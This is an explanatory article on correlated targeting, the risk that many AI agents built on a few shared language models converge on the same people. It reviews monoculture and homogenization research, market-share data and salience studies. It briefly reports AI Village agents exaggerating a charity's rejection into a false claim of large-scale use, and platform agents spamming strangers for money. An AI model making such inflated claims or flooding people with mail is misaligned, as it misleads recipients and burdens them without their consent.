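# Correlated targeting: when AI agents built on the same models choose the same people and organisations

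## What correlated targeting is

Correlated targeting is the risk that many AI agents, working separately but running on the same few language models, will choose the same people and organisations. An agent that must decide whom to write to, ask for help or report a problem to often has many suitable options. If the agents share a model, they may tend to choose the same one, which then receives far more messages than any one agent sent or any one owner intended. Correlated targeting is related to outcome homogenization, in which the same individuals get the same outcome from many separate decision-makers.

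On 2 September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited letters in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Both senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents. The first wrote that it had a server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. Neither this goal nor the three rules that came with it mentioned Schneier. He guessed that the models had learned from their training data to write to him about security problems, and added that many humans do the same. Two letters are a small burden, but a reader of the blog asked what happens when a thousand agents reach the same conclusion about the same researchers.

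An *agent* here is a language model with tools, such as email or a browser, and a goal that it pursues over many steps. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes one more plainly as a text generator whose output goes straight into another program instead of waiting for a user to review it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 leading products, used a stricter test. It included only systems that could work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in the world and cope with under-specified instructions. It also notes that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intention. Under-specified instructions matter most for this topic because they can leave the choice of person to the agent. "Get an expert's opinion on this", for example,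 doesn't say which expert, so the agent has to pick one.

An agent's choice of recipient depends on what is in the model's context. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the cycle in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue goals and talk in a group chat. A session opens with a prompt containing the agent's identity, tools, goal, recent chat and memory file. The model reasons about what to do, takes one action, such as a click or a message, and repeats the loop. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to its memory. A recipient's name can come from the model's training, a web search, another agent's message or the agent's own notes.

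An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Many instances share the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that govern how a model responds, so agents run by unconnected people can tend towards the same choices. Their answers won't always match, because their prompts differ and models usually generate text with some randomness. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it its goal. A *target* is any person or organisation the agent chooses to act on or contact. The term doesn't imply hostility, so a charity that receives a donation is also a target.

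*Correlated targeting* means that separate agents choose the same targets more often than the same number of choosers with independent sources of judgement would. Two hundred people looking for a security expert would also tend to choose the same few names, so a full inbox is weak evidence of correlated targeting by itself. The relevant measure is *excess concentration*, which is how much more concentrated the agents' choices are than those of a stated comparison group, such as humans or a mixture of models.

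### What else fills an inbox

Some of the crowding would happen even if the senders were human. AI Weirdness's writer comes up in searches for "AI writers" and gets unsolicited AI-related email as a result. Agents that use the same search engines as people will find the same names. Popular websites have a similar effect. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo mentions the founder of a product called DB Pro, who posted on the technology forum Hacker News and then heard from two agents from different services. A human salesperson could easily have found the founder the same way.

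A model may also favour someone because of an accident in its training data. Given ten equally qualified and equally well-known lawyers, it might name the same one four times out of ten. People wouldn't converge on that lawyer, and a different model might not either. Fame and quirks like this both make agents alike before any agent has taken the others into account. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), an experimental study of coordination games, calls this primary monoculture and distinguishes it from strategic monoculture, in which agents become more or less alike in response to incentives.

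Agents can also choose the same recipient by imitating one another. Agents in the AI Village once built a benefits checker and pitched it to nonprofits, and Heifer International, a charity, sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful and saved a note in memory to include it in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. A recipient's name could spread the same way. If one agent noted that a certain professor answers email and the others read the note, the professor could get 27 letters. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise distinguishes conformity, which arises while agents interact, from monoculture, which is already present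 in the way someone specified the system.

A recipient can't tell whether agents chose them because of fame, a quirk of the model, or imitation between agents, but an experimenter can separate these causes. If people are given the same task, the crowding they produce is the share that fame explains. Switching to a different model should remove crowding caused by a quirk of the original one, and isolating the agents from each other should remove crowding caused by imitation. Recipients can't run these tests, which is one reason anecdotes about agent mail are hard to interpret.

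Bulk mail from one source is a different problem from correlated targeting. In September 2026, agents on a platform called iLands were writing to strangers to offer their services. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes them as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen messages received in two days from agents that offered to do research and needed income to buy more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. The iLands agents pick their own recipients, so correlated targeting may play some part. But a single platform supplies the agents and their email addresses, and it could stop the mail. The source can also be a single agent, such as one described by AI Weirdness that sent six emails within a minute.

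Unlike conspiracy, correlated targeting doesn't require agents to exchange messages or settle on a plan. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that competing firms' agents may converge on similar strategies without collaborating if they run on similar models and overlapping data. It also says that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, which goes too far, since people write to Schneier without anyone organising them.

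Finally, correlated targeting differs from a deliberate attack in that nobody's instructions name the target. Changing the model may well change who gets the mail, whereas in a deliberate attack the victim stays the same because someone has named them in the instructions.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose that a model, given a certain task, picks target *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Two agents on that model make separate draws, so the chance that both pick target *i* is *p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ. Adding this up over all the targets gives the chance that the two agents pick the same one, whichever it is:

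overlap rate = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

Economists call the same sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. The *effective number of targets* is one divided by the overlap rate, which gives the number of equally likely targets that would produce the same overlap.

Suppose 200 agents must each write to one of 100 suitable recipients. If the model is equally likely to choose any of them, each recipient has a 0.01 probability of being chosen by a given agent and receives 2 letters on average. The overlap rate is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and the effective number of targets is 100. The letters would still be spread unevenly by chance, and the recipient with the most would typically get six or seven.

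Now let one name have probability 0.3, while the other 99 share the remaining 0.7 evenly, at about 0.007 each. The favourite can expect 60 letters and everybody else about 1.4. The overlap rate is 0.3² + 99 × 0.007², or roughly 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.095, and the effective number of targets falls to about 10.5. (That figure can mislead. It does not mean that ten or eleven people share the load, because one person carries nearly a third of it.)

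The agents in this example could not see one another, so none influenced another's choice, and seven in ten wrote to somebody other than the favourite. Anyone who inspected a single agent would find a reasonable choice that needed no correction. A skewed preference shared by all the agents is enough to concentrate messages on one person.

With two models the sum becomes *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ, where the *q*s are the second model's probabilities. If the second model also gives 0.3 to one name, and it is the same name the first model favours, the overlap between an agent on one model and an agent on the other is 0.095, exactly as if they shared a model. If the models favour different names, the overlap falls to about 0.009, slightly less than if neither had a favourite. The table shows the effect on the 200 letters.

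| Who the 200 agents are | Letters the favourite expects | Overlap rate | Effective number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no favourite | 2 (everyone) | 0.01 | 100 |
| One model, one favourite | 60 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| Two models, 100 agents each, different favourites | 31 (each of two) | 0.052 | 19.2 |
| Two models, 100 agents each, same favourite | 60 | 0.095 | 10.5 |

Using a mixture of models reduces overlap only to the extent that the models choose differently. The two-distribution formula also applies to agents that share a model but have different instructions, since a change in wording can shift the probabilities. An overlap rate is therefore specific to a task, and we can infer little from a high rate for "name a security expert" about the rate for "find a plumber in Leeds".

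The overlap rate measures how concentrated the agents' choices are, but not how many letters they send. With 1,000 agents instead of 200, the rate would still be 0.095, but the favourite would get 300 letters instead of 60. The rate also doesn't separate excess concentration from ordinary fame, which requires a second measurement of how humans choose. If 200 human choosers each picked the favourite with probability 0.1 and spread the rest of their choices evenly, they would send that person 20 letters, and their overlap rate would be about 0.018. Of the agents' 60 letters, 40 would then be excess.

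### The argument in five premises

The case for taking correlated targeting seriously runs as follows.

1. Many agents run on few models.
2. Agents on the same model, given similar open-ended tasks, choose alike.
3. What they choose alike are salient people and organisations, where salience is how readily a name comes up for a given task.
4. The agents do not spread out unaided.
5. The total is a burden on the target, in time, attention or money, that no single agent sees.

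Without premise 2, the probabilities are close to even, so the agents' choices don't concentrate on a few targets. Premise 3 determines only which targets they concentrate on. Agents built on a model with a strange quirk could target an obscure plumber as heavily as a famous cryptographer. Premise 3 matters because it makes the victims predictable, and because it is where fame and the model's own preferences are hardest to separate.

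Premise 4 could fail if agents randomise their choices. Choosing a recipient is often a case of anti-coordination, where each agent does better by choosing differently from the others, because the hundredth letter is less likely to get an answer than the first. An agent could in principle work out that many copies of itself face the same choice, and pick a name at random. Premise 5 depends heavily on who the target is. A large company's help desk would hardly notice sixty extra messages, but a person who reads all their own mail would.

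Premise 1 is the easiest to check, because companies publish figures on it. There can be far more agents than models. Axios' *The bot population bomb* explains that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people typically run on their own computers, calls on bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Each copy has its own owner and tasks, but a handful of models make the choices.

Staufer and colleagues found the same pattern among commercial products at the end of 2025. Almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran models of their own. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose between providers, which reduces the dependence a little, but the choice is mostly among the same big families.

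Newer spending figures are consistent with this. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on access to models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so a second source would be useful. Under the overlap formula, these shares give a chance of about 0.41 that two randomly chosen dollars go to the same company, or an effective number of roughly two and a half suppliers. The effective number of models will be somewhat higher because each supplier sells several.

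The leaders are different when usage is measured by text processed instead of money spent. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that customer accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of all tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. OpenRouter infers which accounts these are from signals such as how often an account calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another, so a person may still be supervising closely. Models with downloadable weights handled 78% of the tokens in the week of 23 November, while closed models took nearly three-quarters of the spending.

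Traffic is still concentrated in a few models. In the week to 22 November, a single DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 31%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The top four models, two of them from DeepSeek, handled about half. A year earlier, the leading model was Grok 4.1 Fast, with 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12%, according to OpenRouter's own figures. The leader's share more than doubled in a year when OpenRouter added nearly two new models a day.

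These token and dollar figures are only proxies for the measure that correlated targeting requires, a count of how often agents pick a recipient, broken down by model. Yicai Global warns that OpenRouter's data leave out the model companies' own interfaces, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps, and so do not represent the whole market. Tokens are also a poor count of decisions. Agents send their earlier work back to the model at every step, so in November the agent-like accounts produced 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the responses. Much of what agents do is programming, which may never involve writing to a stranger.

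Still, premise 1 looks sound. The market leaders differ depending on whether we rank by spending or traffic, but there are only a few of them either way. The leaders can change within months, and the people and organisations that agents contact most might change with them. The other four premises concern what agents do and the burden on the people they contact. Market shares can't show whether those premises are true, so each has to be tested.

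## Shared models and shared outcomes

Premise 2 is that agents built on the same model make similar choices. Much of the relevant research began with hiring, because many employers screen applicants with software from the same few vendors. This is an example of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems that share parts such as training data.

One risk of monoculture is that a single fault will hurt everyone at once, as one disease can wipe out a field with only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a fault. In their model, each firm wants to hire one person. It can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking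 the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

### How a better ranking can leave both firms worse off

A simplified version has two firms and one outstanding candidate, Maria. All the other candidates are equally ordinary. Each firm's own ranking puts Maria first 60% of the time, and the vendor's ranking does so 80% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her too far down the list to be chosen.

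If each firm does its own ranking, the chance that both miss Maria is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The chance that one of them hires her is therefore 0.84, or 0.42 for each firm.

Suppose one firm switches to the vendor. When it hires first, it gets Maria with probability 0.8. When it hires second, it can get her only if its rival missed her, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Its overall chance rises to 0.56, the average of the two, while the rival's falls to 0.36. The rival can then raise its chance to 0.40 by switching too.

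| Chance that a firm hires Maria | Rival does its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does its own ranking | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Each firm does better using the vendor whatever its rival does, yet when both use it, each has a 0.40 chance of hiring Maria, compared with 0.42 when both use their own rankings. The vendor is right more often than either firm, but sharing its list gives the firms one chance to spot her instead of two.

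Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name. In other words, the top name on a new ranking is a better choice than the second name on the old one. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They fail in some other models. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time, the second name on a list is as good a choice as the top name on a new one, so firms lose nothing by sharing a ranking.

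The losses in their examples are small. In one with two firms, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower when both share the ranking. In another with three firms, each ends up with 0.551 instead of 0.552. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach, however many firms and rankings there are. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon.) The proof requires that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

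### Failed by every system

These results measure the loss to employers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied applicants instead, and asked whether shared components make different systems fail the same people. They measured homogenization as the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently.

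Suppose two systems each screen the same 1,000 good applicants. The first wrongly rejects 200 of them and the second wrongly rejects 100. If the errors were independent, both systems would reject 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the applicants, or 20 people. If both systems actually reject the same 60 people, the measure is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. A value of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance produces. The maximum in this example is 5, which happens if the first system rejects all 100 people the second rejects. The measure divides by the expected rate because inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance alone.

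To test the effect of shared training data, the researchers built models for tasks such as predicting whether somebody has a job or health insurance. In one condition, they trained all the models on the same people's records, and in the other, they trained each model on a different sample of the same population. Sharing records raised homogenization across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so checking each model's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the difference.

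The results for shared *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. In one experiment, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch on the celebrity photos were the most homogeneous, although the researchers had expected the most homogenization from models built on CLIP, a shared image model. The researchers guess that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photos. In experiments with text, homogenization was highest when developers left the shared model untouched and trained only a small classifier on top, as the researchers had predicted. But a method that left 99.92% of the shared model's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as retraining all of them.

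The mixed result is less of a problem for premise 2 than it might seem, because developers who build agents on Claude or GPT typically change only the instructions, not the weights. Their agents are therefore closest to the unmodified model, which was the most homogeneous case in the text experiments.

Commercial systems show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) covers products from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three competing systems for each task. In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together and succeeded together more often than independent systems would. On one dataset of spoken commands, the error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. All three systems failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent, which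 gives a homogenization measure of nearly 5.

Some of this is probably because certain recordings and pictures are harder than others. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the pattern only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly three and a half times harder than average. When two dermatologists and two models classified the same 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more than the models' did. Models' results can therefore overlap more than chance predicts and still overlap less than people's do.

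The newest evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 4 million real job applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, and a model for each position decided whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would produce. The researchers also simulated people applying more widely, and found that each would have to send 25 applications to bring the share with no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

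The researchers compared their results with an earlier study of human-era hiring, which had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Rejections in that study closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is suggestive, but the earlier study used invented applicants, who probably differed less in quality than real ones do. Real applicants to pymetrics positions also carried the same game results from one application to the next, so the vendor's customers relied on the same information about each person as well as the same model builder. For every applicant, the simulation found at least one model that would have recommended them.

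### From rejected everywhere to chosen everywhere

This research is mainly about people whom every system rejects, while correlated targeting is about people whom many agents pick. When places are limited, a shared ranking produces both. Suppose 20 employers each interview a quarter of the applicants. If they share one ranking, a quarter of the applicants get 20 interviews each and the rest get none. If they rank independently, the typical applicant gets about five interviews, and only 0.3% get none (0.75²⁰).

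*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies firms that share a hiring algorithm. If they simply interview its highest scorers, they all interview the same people. This hurts the firms, because an interview is worth less when several other firms are interviewing the same candidate. Correlated targeting is very similar, except that agents send letters instead of firms holding interviews.

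We can also apply the homogenization measure to selections instead of failures. In the earlier example of 200 agents with one favourite, two agents choose the same recipient 9.5 times as often as they would if every recipient were equally likely. This ratio is the overlap rate multiplied by the number of recipients.

Correlated targeting can do damage at levels of agreement that would leave most job applicants with plenty of offers. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) treat rejection in hiring as most serious when it is total, because one job offer can rescue someone whom every other employer turned down. (The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have analysed when such exclusion is unfair.) Contacts can do harm without every agent choosing the same target. The favourite in the example has a full inbox even though 70% of the agents wrote to someone else.

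The employers' losses don't carry over either. A candidate who takes a job leaves the market, so the next firm has to move down its list, but someone who receives a letter can still be sent more, and the next agent usually can't tell that anyone else has written. Nothing in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model corresponds to the hundredth letter to the same person. The later proof that the loss is at most a factor of two doesn't help, because it counts only the value that firms get from their hires and leaves out any burden on the people they choose.

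Being chosen is also usually good for a job applicant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated job market in which applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same language model. The successful applicants had several offers and could pick the best one. An expert who gets 60 requests for help can also pick the best one, but has to spend time reading them all first.

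The basic finding that shared components tend to make separate decisions more alike still applies to AI agents choosing targets. So do the warnings that the effect depends on how developers use those components and that human decisions may be just as similar to one another.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Most of the systems in the hiring research were small models that each did one job. Kim and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with large language models. They collected answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Two good models will agree on many questions just because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong.

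When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced 33% agreement. On Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. The researchers estimated that two average models from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors, compared with about 74% for two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average. If this pattern continues, agents from competing companies will become more alike as their models improve.

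In a third test, which came closer to choosing people, the researchers had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. Different models' departures from the human ratings had an average correlation of roughly 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. But some of the résumés were poor matches for the job, and a careful human might have rejected them everywhere too.

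The same problem affects the multiple-choice results, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model that allows for both differences. Garg also worked on the original study. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

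This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by first analysing only OpenAI's models, which appeared almost uncorrelated. When they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had seemed hard. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

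Fame can lead agents to choose the same targets, just as difficult questions can lead models to make the same errors. Human choosers also respond to fame, so they are a better baseline for correlated targeting than statistical independence. The choice of baseline doesn't change how much mail a target receives.

Researchers have also compared forecasts by models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models leaned towards "yes". Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, but removing the questions where this was likely left the average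 correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

These numbers probably make the models look more alike than they are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing in common except not knowing the answers. The comparison with humans is also loose, because the human range comes from different studies. The models are now old, and Spiro couldn't separate the possible causes, which include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods.

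### How many choosers ten agents amount to

Correlations are hard to interpret by themselves, but we can convert them into an *effective number of choosers*, the number of independent choosers who would provide as much information as a given group of correlated ones. The idea comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten people in one household than from interviewing ten strangers.

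Suppose that *N* agents each make an estimate. Every agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of the *N* estimates then has an error with variance

(1/*N*²) × [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/*N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The first term in the square brackets on the left comes from the agents' individual errors. The second comes from the *N*(*N* − 1) ways to pair one agent with another. If the agents were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be just σ²/*N*. To find how many independent agents would do as well as the correlated group, we set σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above and solve:

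N_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten agents, N_eff is 10 when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. Between those values, each additional agent increases N_eff by less than the one before, and N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to copies of small language models answering questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong option. Agents on the same model had an average error correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 choosers. Even a million would count as less than 1.5. Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them count as about 2.2.

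The agents behind these figures answered separately, so they couldn't have copied one another. Copies of each model shared that model's weak spots. The researchers also let copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. The market with ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% for one agent answering alone. Varying the number of agents from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

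N_eff measures how much independent information the agents' choices contain, not how many actions they take, so ten agents that count as 1.4 choosers can still send ten letters. The formula also assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, which won't be true of a population that mixes several models. But it explains why many agents can offer very little variety of judgement.

### Preference training as a cause

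Begin and colleagues also looked for the source of the correlation by comparing published versions of the same models from before and after preference training. Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that a person or another model preferred. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for ten agents.

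| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Effective choosers before | Effective choosers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The correlation rose in all three cases. The Princeton result looks the most dramatic but is the least reliable, because that model was right only 54% of the time before preference training, and answers close to coin flips will look independent whatever produced them. The Tulu models are better evidence because they started with higher accuracy. However, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model improved from 68% to 78% accuracy during preference training, which might explain some of its increase in correlation.

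Preference training is a plausible explanation. If training rewards a model for the answer that people like best, the model will give that answer more probability and acceptable alternatives less. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) had already found that models wrote book reviews and computer code that were less varied than those in their training data, and they suspected that the training that makes models helpful and safe was the cause. A model that has learned to give only positive reviews of a divisive book might also have learned to recommend only one cryptographer, but neither study tested this.

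How alike agents are also depends on randomness and instructions. Developers can set a model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is. In Begin and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Real agents belong to different people and have different instructions, so experiments that give every copy the same prompt probably overestimate how alike real agents are.

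The tests covered only two-option questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, far weaker than the ones that run most agents today. Stronger models might be less correlated because they make fewer mistakes, or more correlated because they have had more of the same training.

### More capable models act more alike

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied actions instead of answers. They gave seven language models 64 situations in a simulated financial market, and each model decided whether to buy or sell and how much. Any competent trader would buy when the price is well below the asset's real value, so they subtracted the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value could explain. They then measured how correlated the remaining trading was between models.

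Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests matched more closely in their remaining behaviour. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main source of the correlation.

Their equation for the variance of the average action is equivalent to the one derived above. They estimate that averaging over any number of models can't reduce the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This implies a correlation of about 0.48. By the formula, an unlimited number of such models would count as only about two independent choosers.

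Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the result. The researchers also averaged five responses from each model to each situation, which removes much of the randomness that would make two individual agents differ. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' general tendencies than of how often two agents will do the same thing.

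Agreement wasn't always harmful in the simulation. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them kept the market price closer to the asset's real value. But when every agent read the same eight misleading comments, which claimed that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it seemed, prices strayed five to seven times further from the real value than in a market of traders who acted at random. Using different models wouldn't help much if the agents all relied on the same search results.

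The studies measured different things, so Ross and colleagues' finding about companies need not conflict with the others. Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with models from different families and found the copies clearly more alike. Ross and colleagues compared different models from the same company with models from different companies. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on far more models and found a small effect. Capable models resemble one another even when they share neither a model nor a company, but together the results suggest that sharing the exact model increases the resemblance a great deal and sharing only the company increases it much less.

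### From wrong answers to chosen people

Nearly all of this is indirect evidence about how agents choose people. A multiple-choice question has one right answer and a few wrong ones, while a request to find a security expert has hundreds of acceptable answers, and an agent that names a famous expert hasn't made a mistake. A correlation of 0.68 on two-option questions doesn't show whether a model would name the expert it names most often 30% of the time or 3%. Agents can also search the web and read their notes before choosing, while the models in most of these tests had only a prompt.

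There are still reasons to expect some carry-over. A model's output depends on how it spreads probability over the options, whether it is answering a trivia question or naming a person. If preference training concentrates that probability for trivia answers, it could do the same for names. The résumé ratings and the simulated trades both involved judgement, and both showed substantial correlation. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* offers more direct evidence, because it compared the choices of models and people. When neither had any incentive to match others or to differ from them, the models' choices were much more alike than the people's.

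Premise 2 is therefore likely to be true in some form, but this research doesn't show how strongly it applies to any particular request. Measuring that requires asking models to name people and organisations, and counting the names.

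## Which people and organisations language models name

Premise 3 is that agents converge on salient people and organisations, the ones that come up most readily for a given task.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't communicate with each other beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Many other places would have worked as well, but the booth stood out, and each student could expect it to stand out to the stranger too. Schelling described choices like this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and game theorists now call them *focal points*.

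In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) experimentally separated two ways an answer can stand out. Some participants simply responded to requests such as "Name any flower", while others tried to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. Somebody whose grandmother grew tulips might simply respond "tulip" because it comes to mind first (*primary salience*), but say "rose" when trying to match, expecting the partner to think of roses (*secondary salience*). Participants who were trying to match agreed more often than those who weren't. Geurts (2015) describes a similar difference between what is salient "for me" and what is salient "for us".

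An agent looking for someone to write to normally just needs a suitable recipient, and gains nothing by choosing the same one as other agents. When people have no reason to coordinate, their answers vary partly because they have lived different lives. Copies of a model have had the same training, so the name that comes up most readily for one copy tends to do so for all of them, and they can converge on a focal point without trying to.

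### How names get into a model

Names that appear more often in the training text should be easier for a model to recall. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) tested this on 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight regions of the world, half from the top quarter for citations and half from the bottom quarter. Papers' reference lists repeat the names of highly cited researchers and their co-authors many times, so those names should appear together more often in the training text.

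Three models listed each researcher's co-authors without searching the web. The score is roughly the share of the expected co-authors that the model got right, according to OpenAlex, a public database of research. All three models scored higher for highly cited researchers than for the others. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 and 0.35, and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.63 and 0.35. The gap was smaller for Llama 4 Scout, which scored 0.49 and 0.32.

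These scores are generous because the researchers compared only surnames and counted similar ones as matches. Highly cited people also tend to have more co-authors, which makes a lucky match more likely. But when the researchers required a much closer match, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, so the gap became proportionally larger. However, when they checked DeepSeek's lists against Google Scholar instead, they found no significant gap in clinical medicine.

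Citation is only one way for a name to enter the training text, and it is not a very good guide to which names do. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people and things, each with a short description such as a person's job and field, and asked the models what they could say about each one. Another model judged the responses, counting a name as recognised only if the response contained a correct, specific fact that nobody could have guessed from the description. The recognition rate for invented people was 2% or less. The table shows the average share of models that recognised the members of some of the groups.

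| Group | Share of models that recognised them |
|---|---|
| Winners of Nobel prizes, Turing Awards and Fields Medals | Over 95% |
| Named machine-learning methods | 92% |
| Open-source software projects | 87% |
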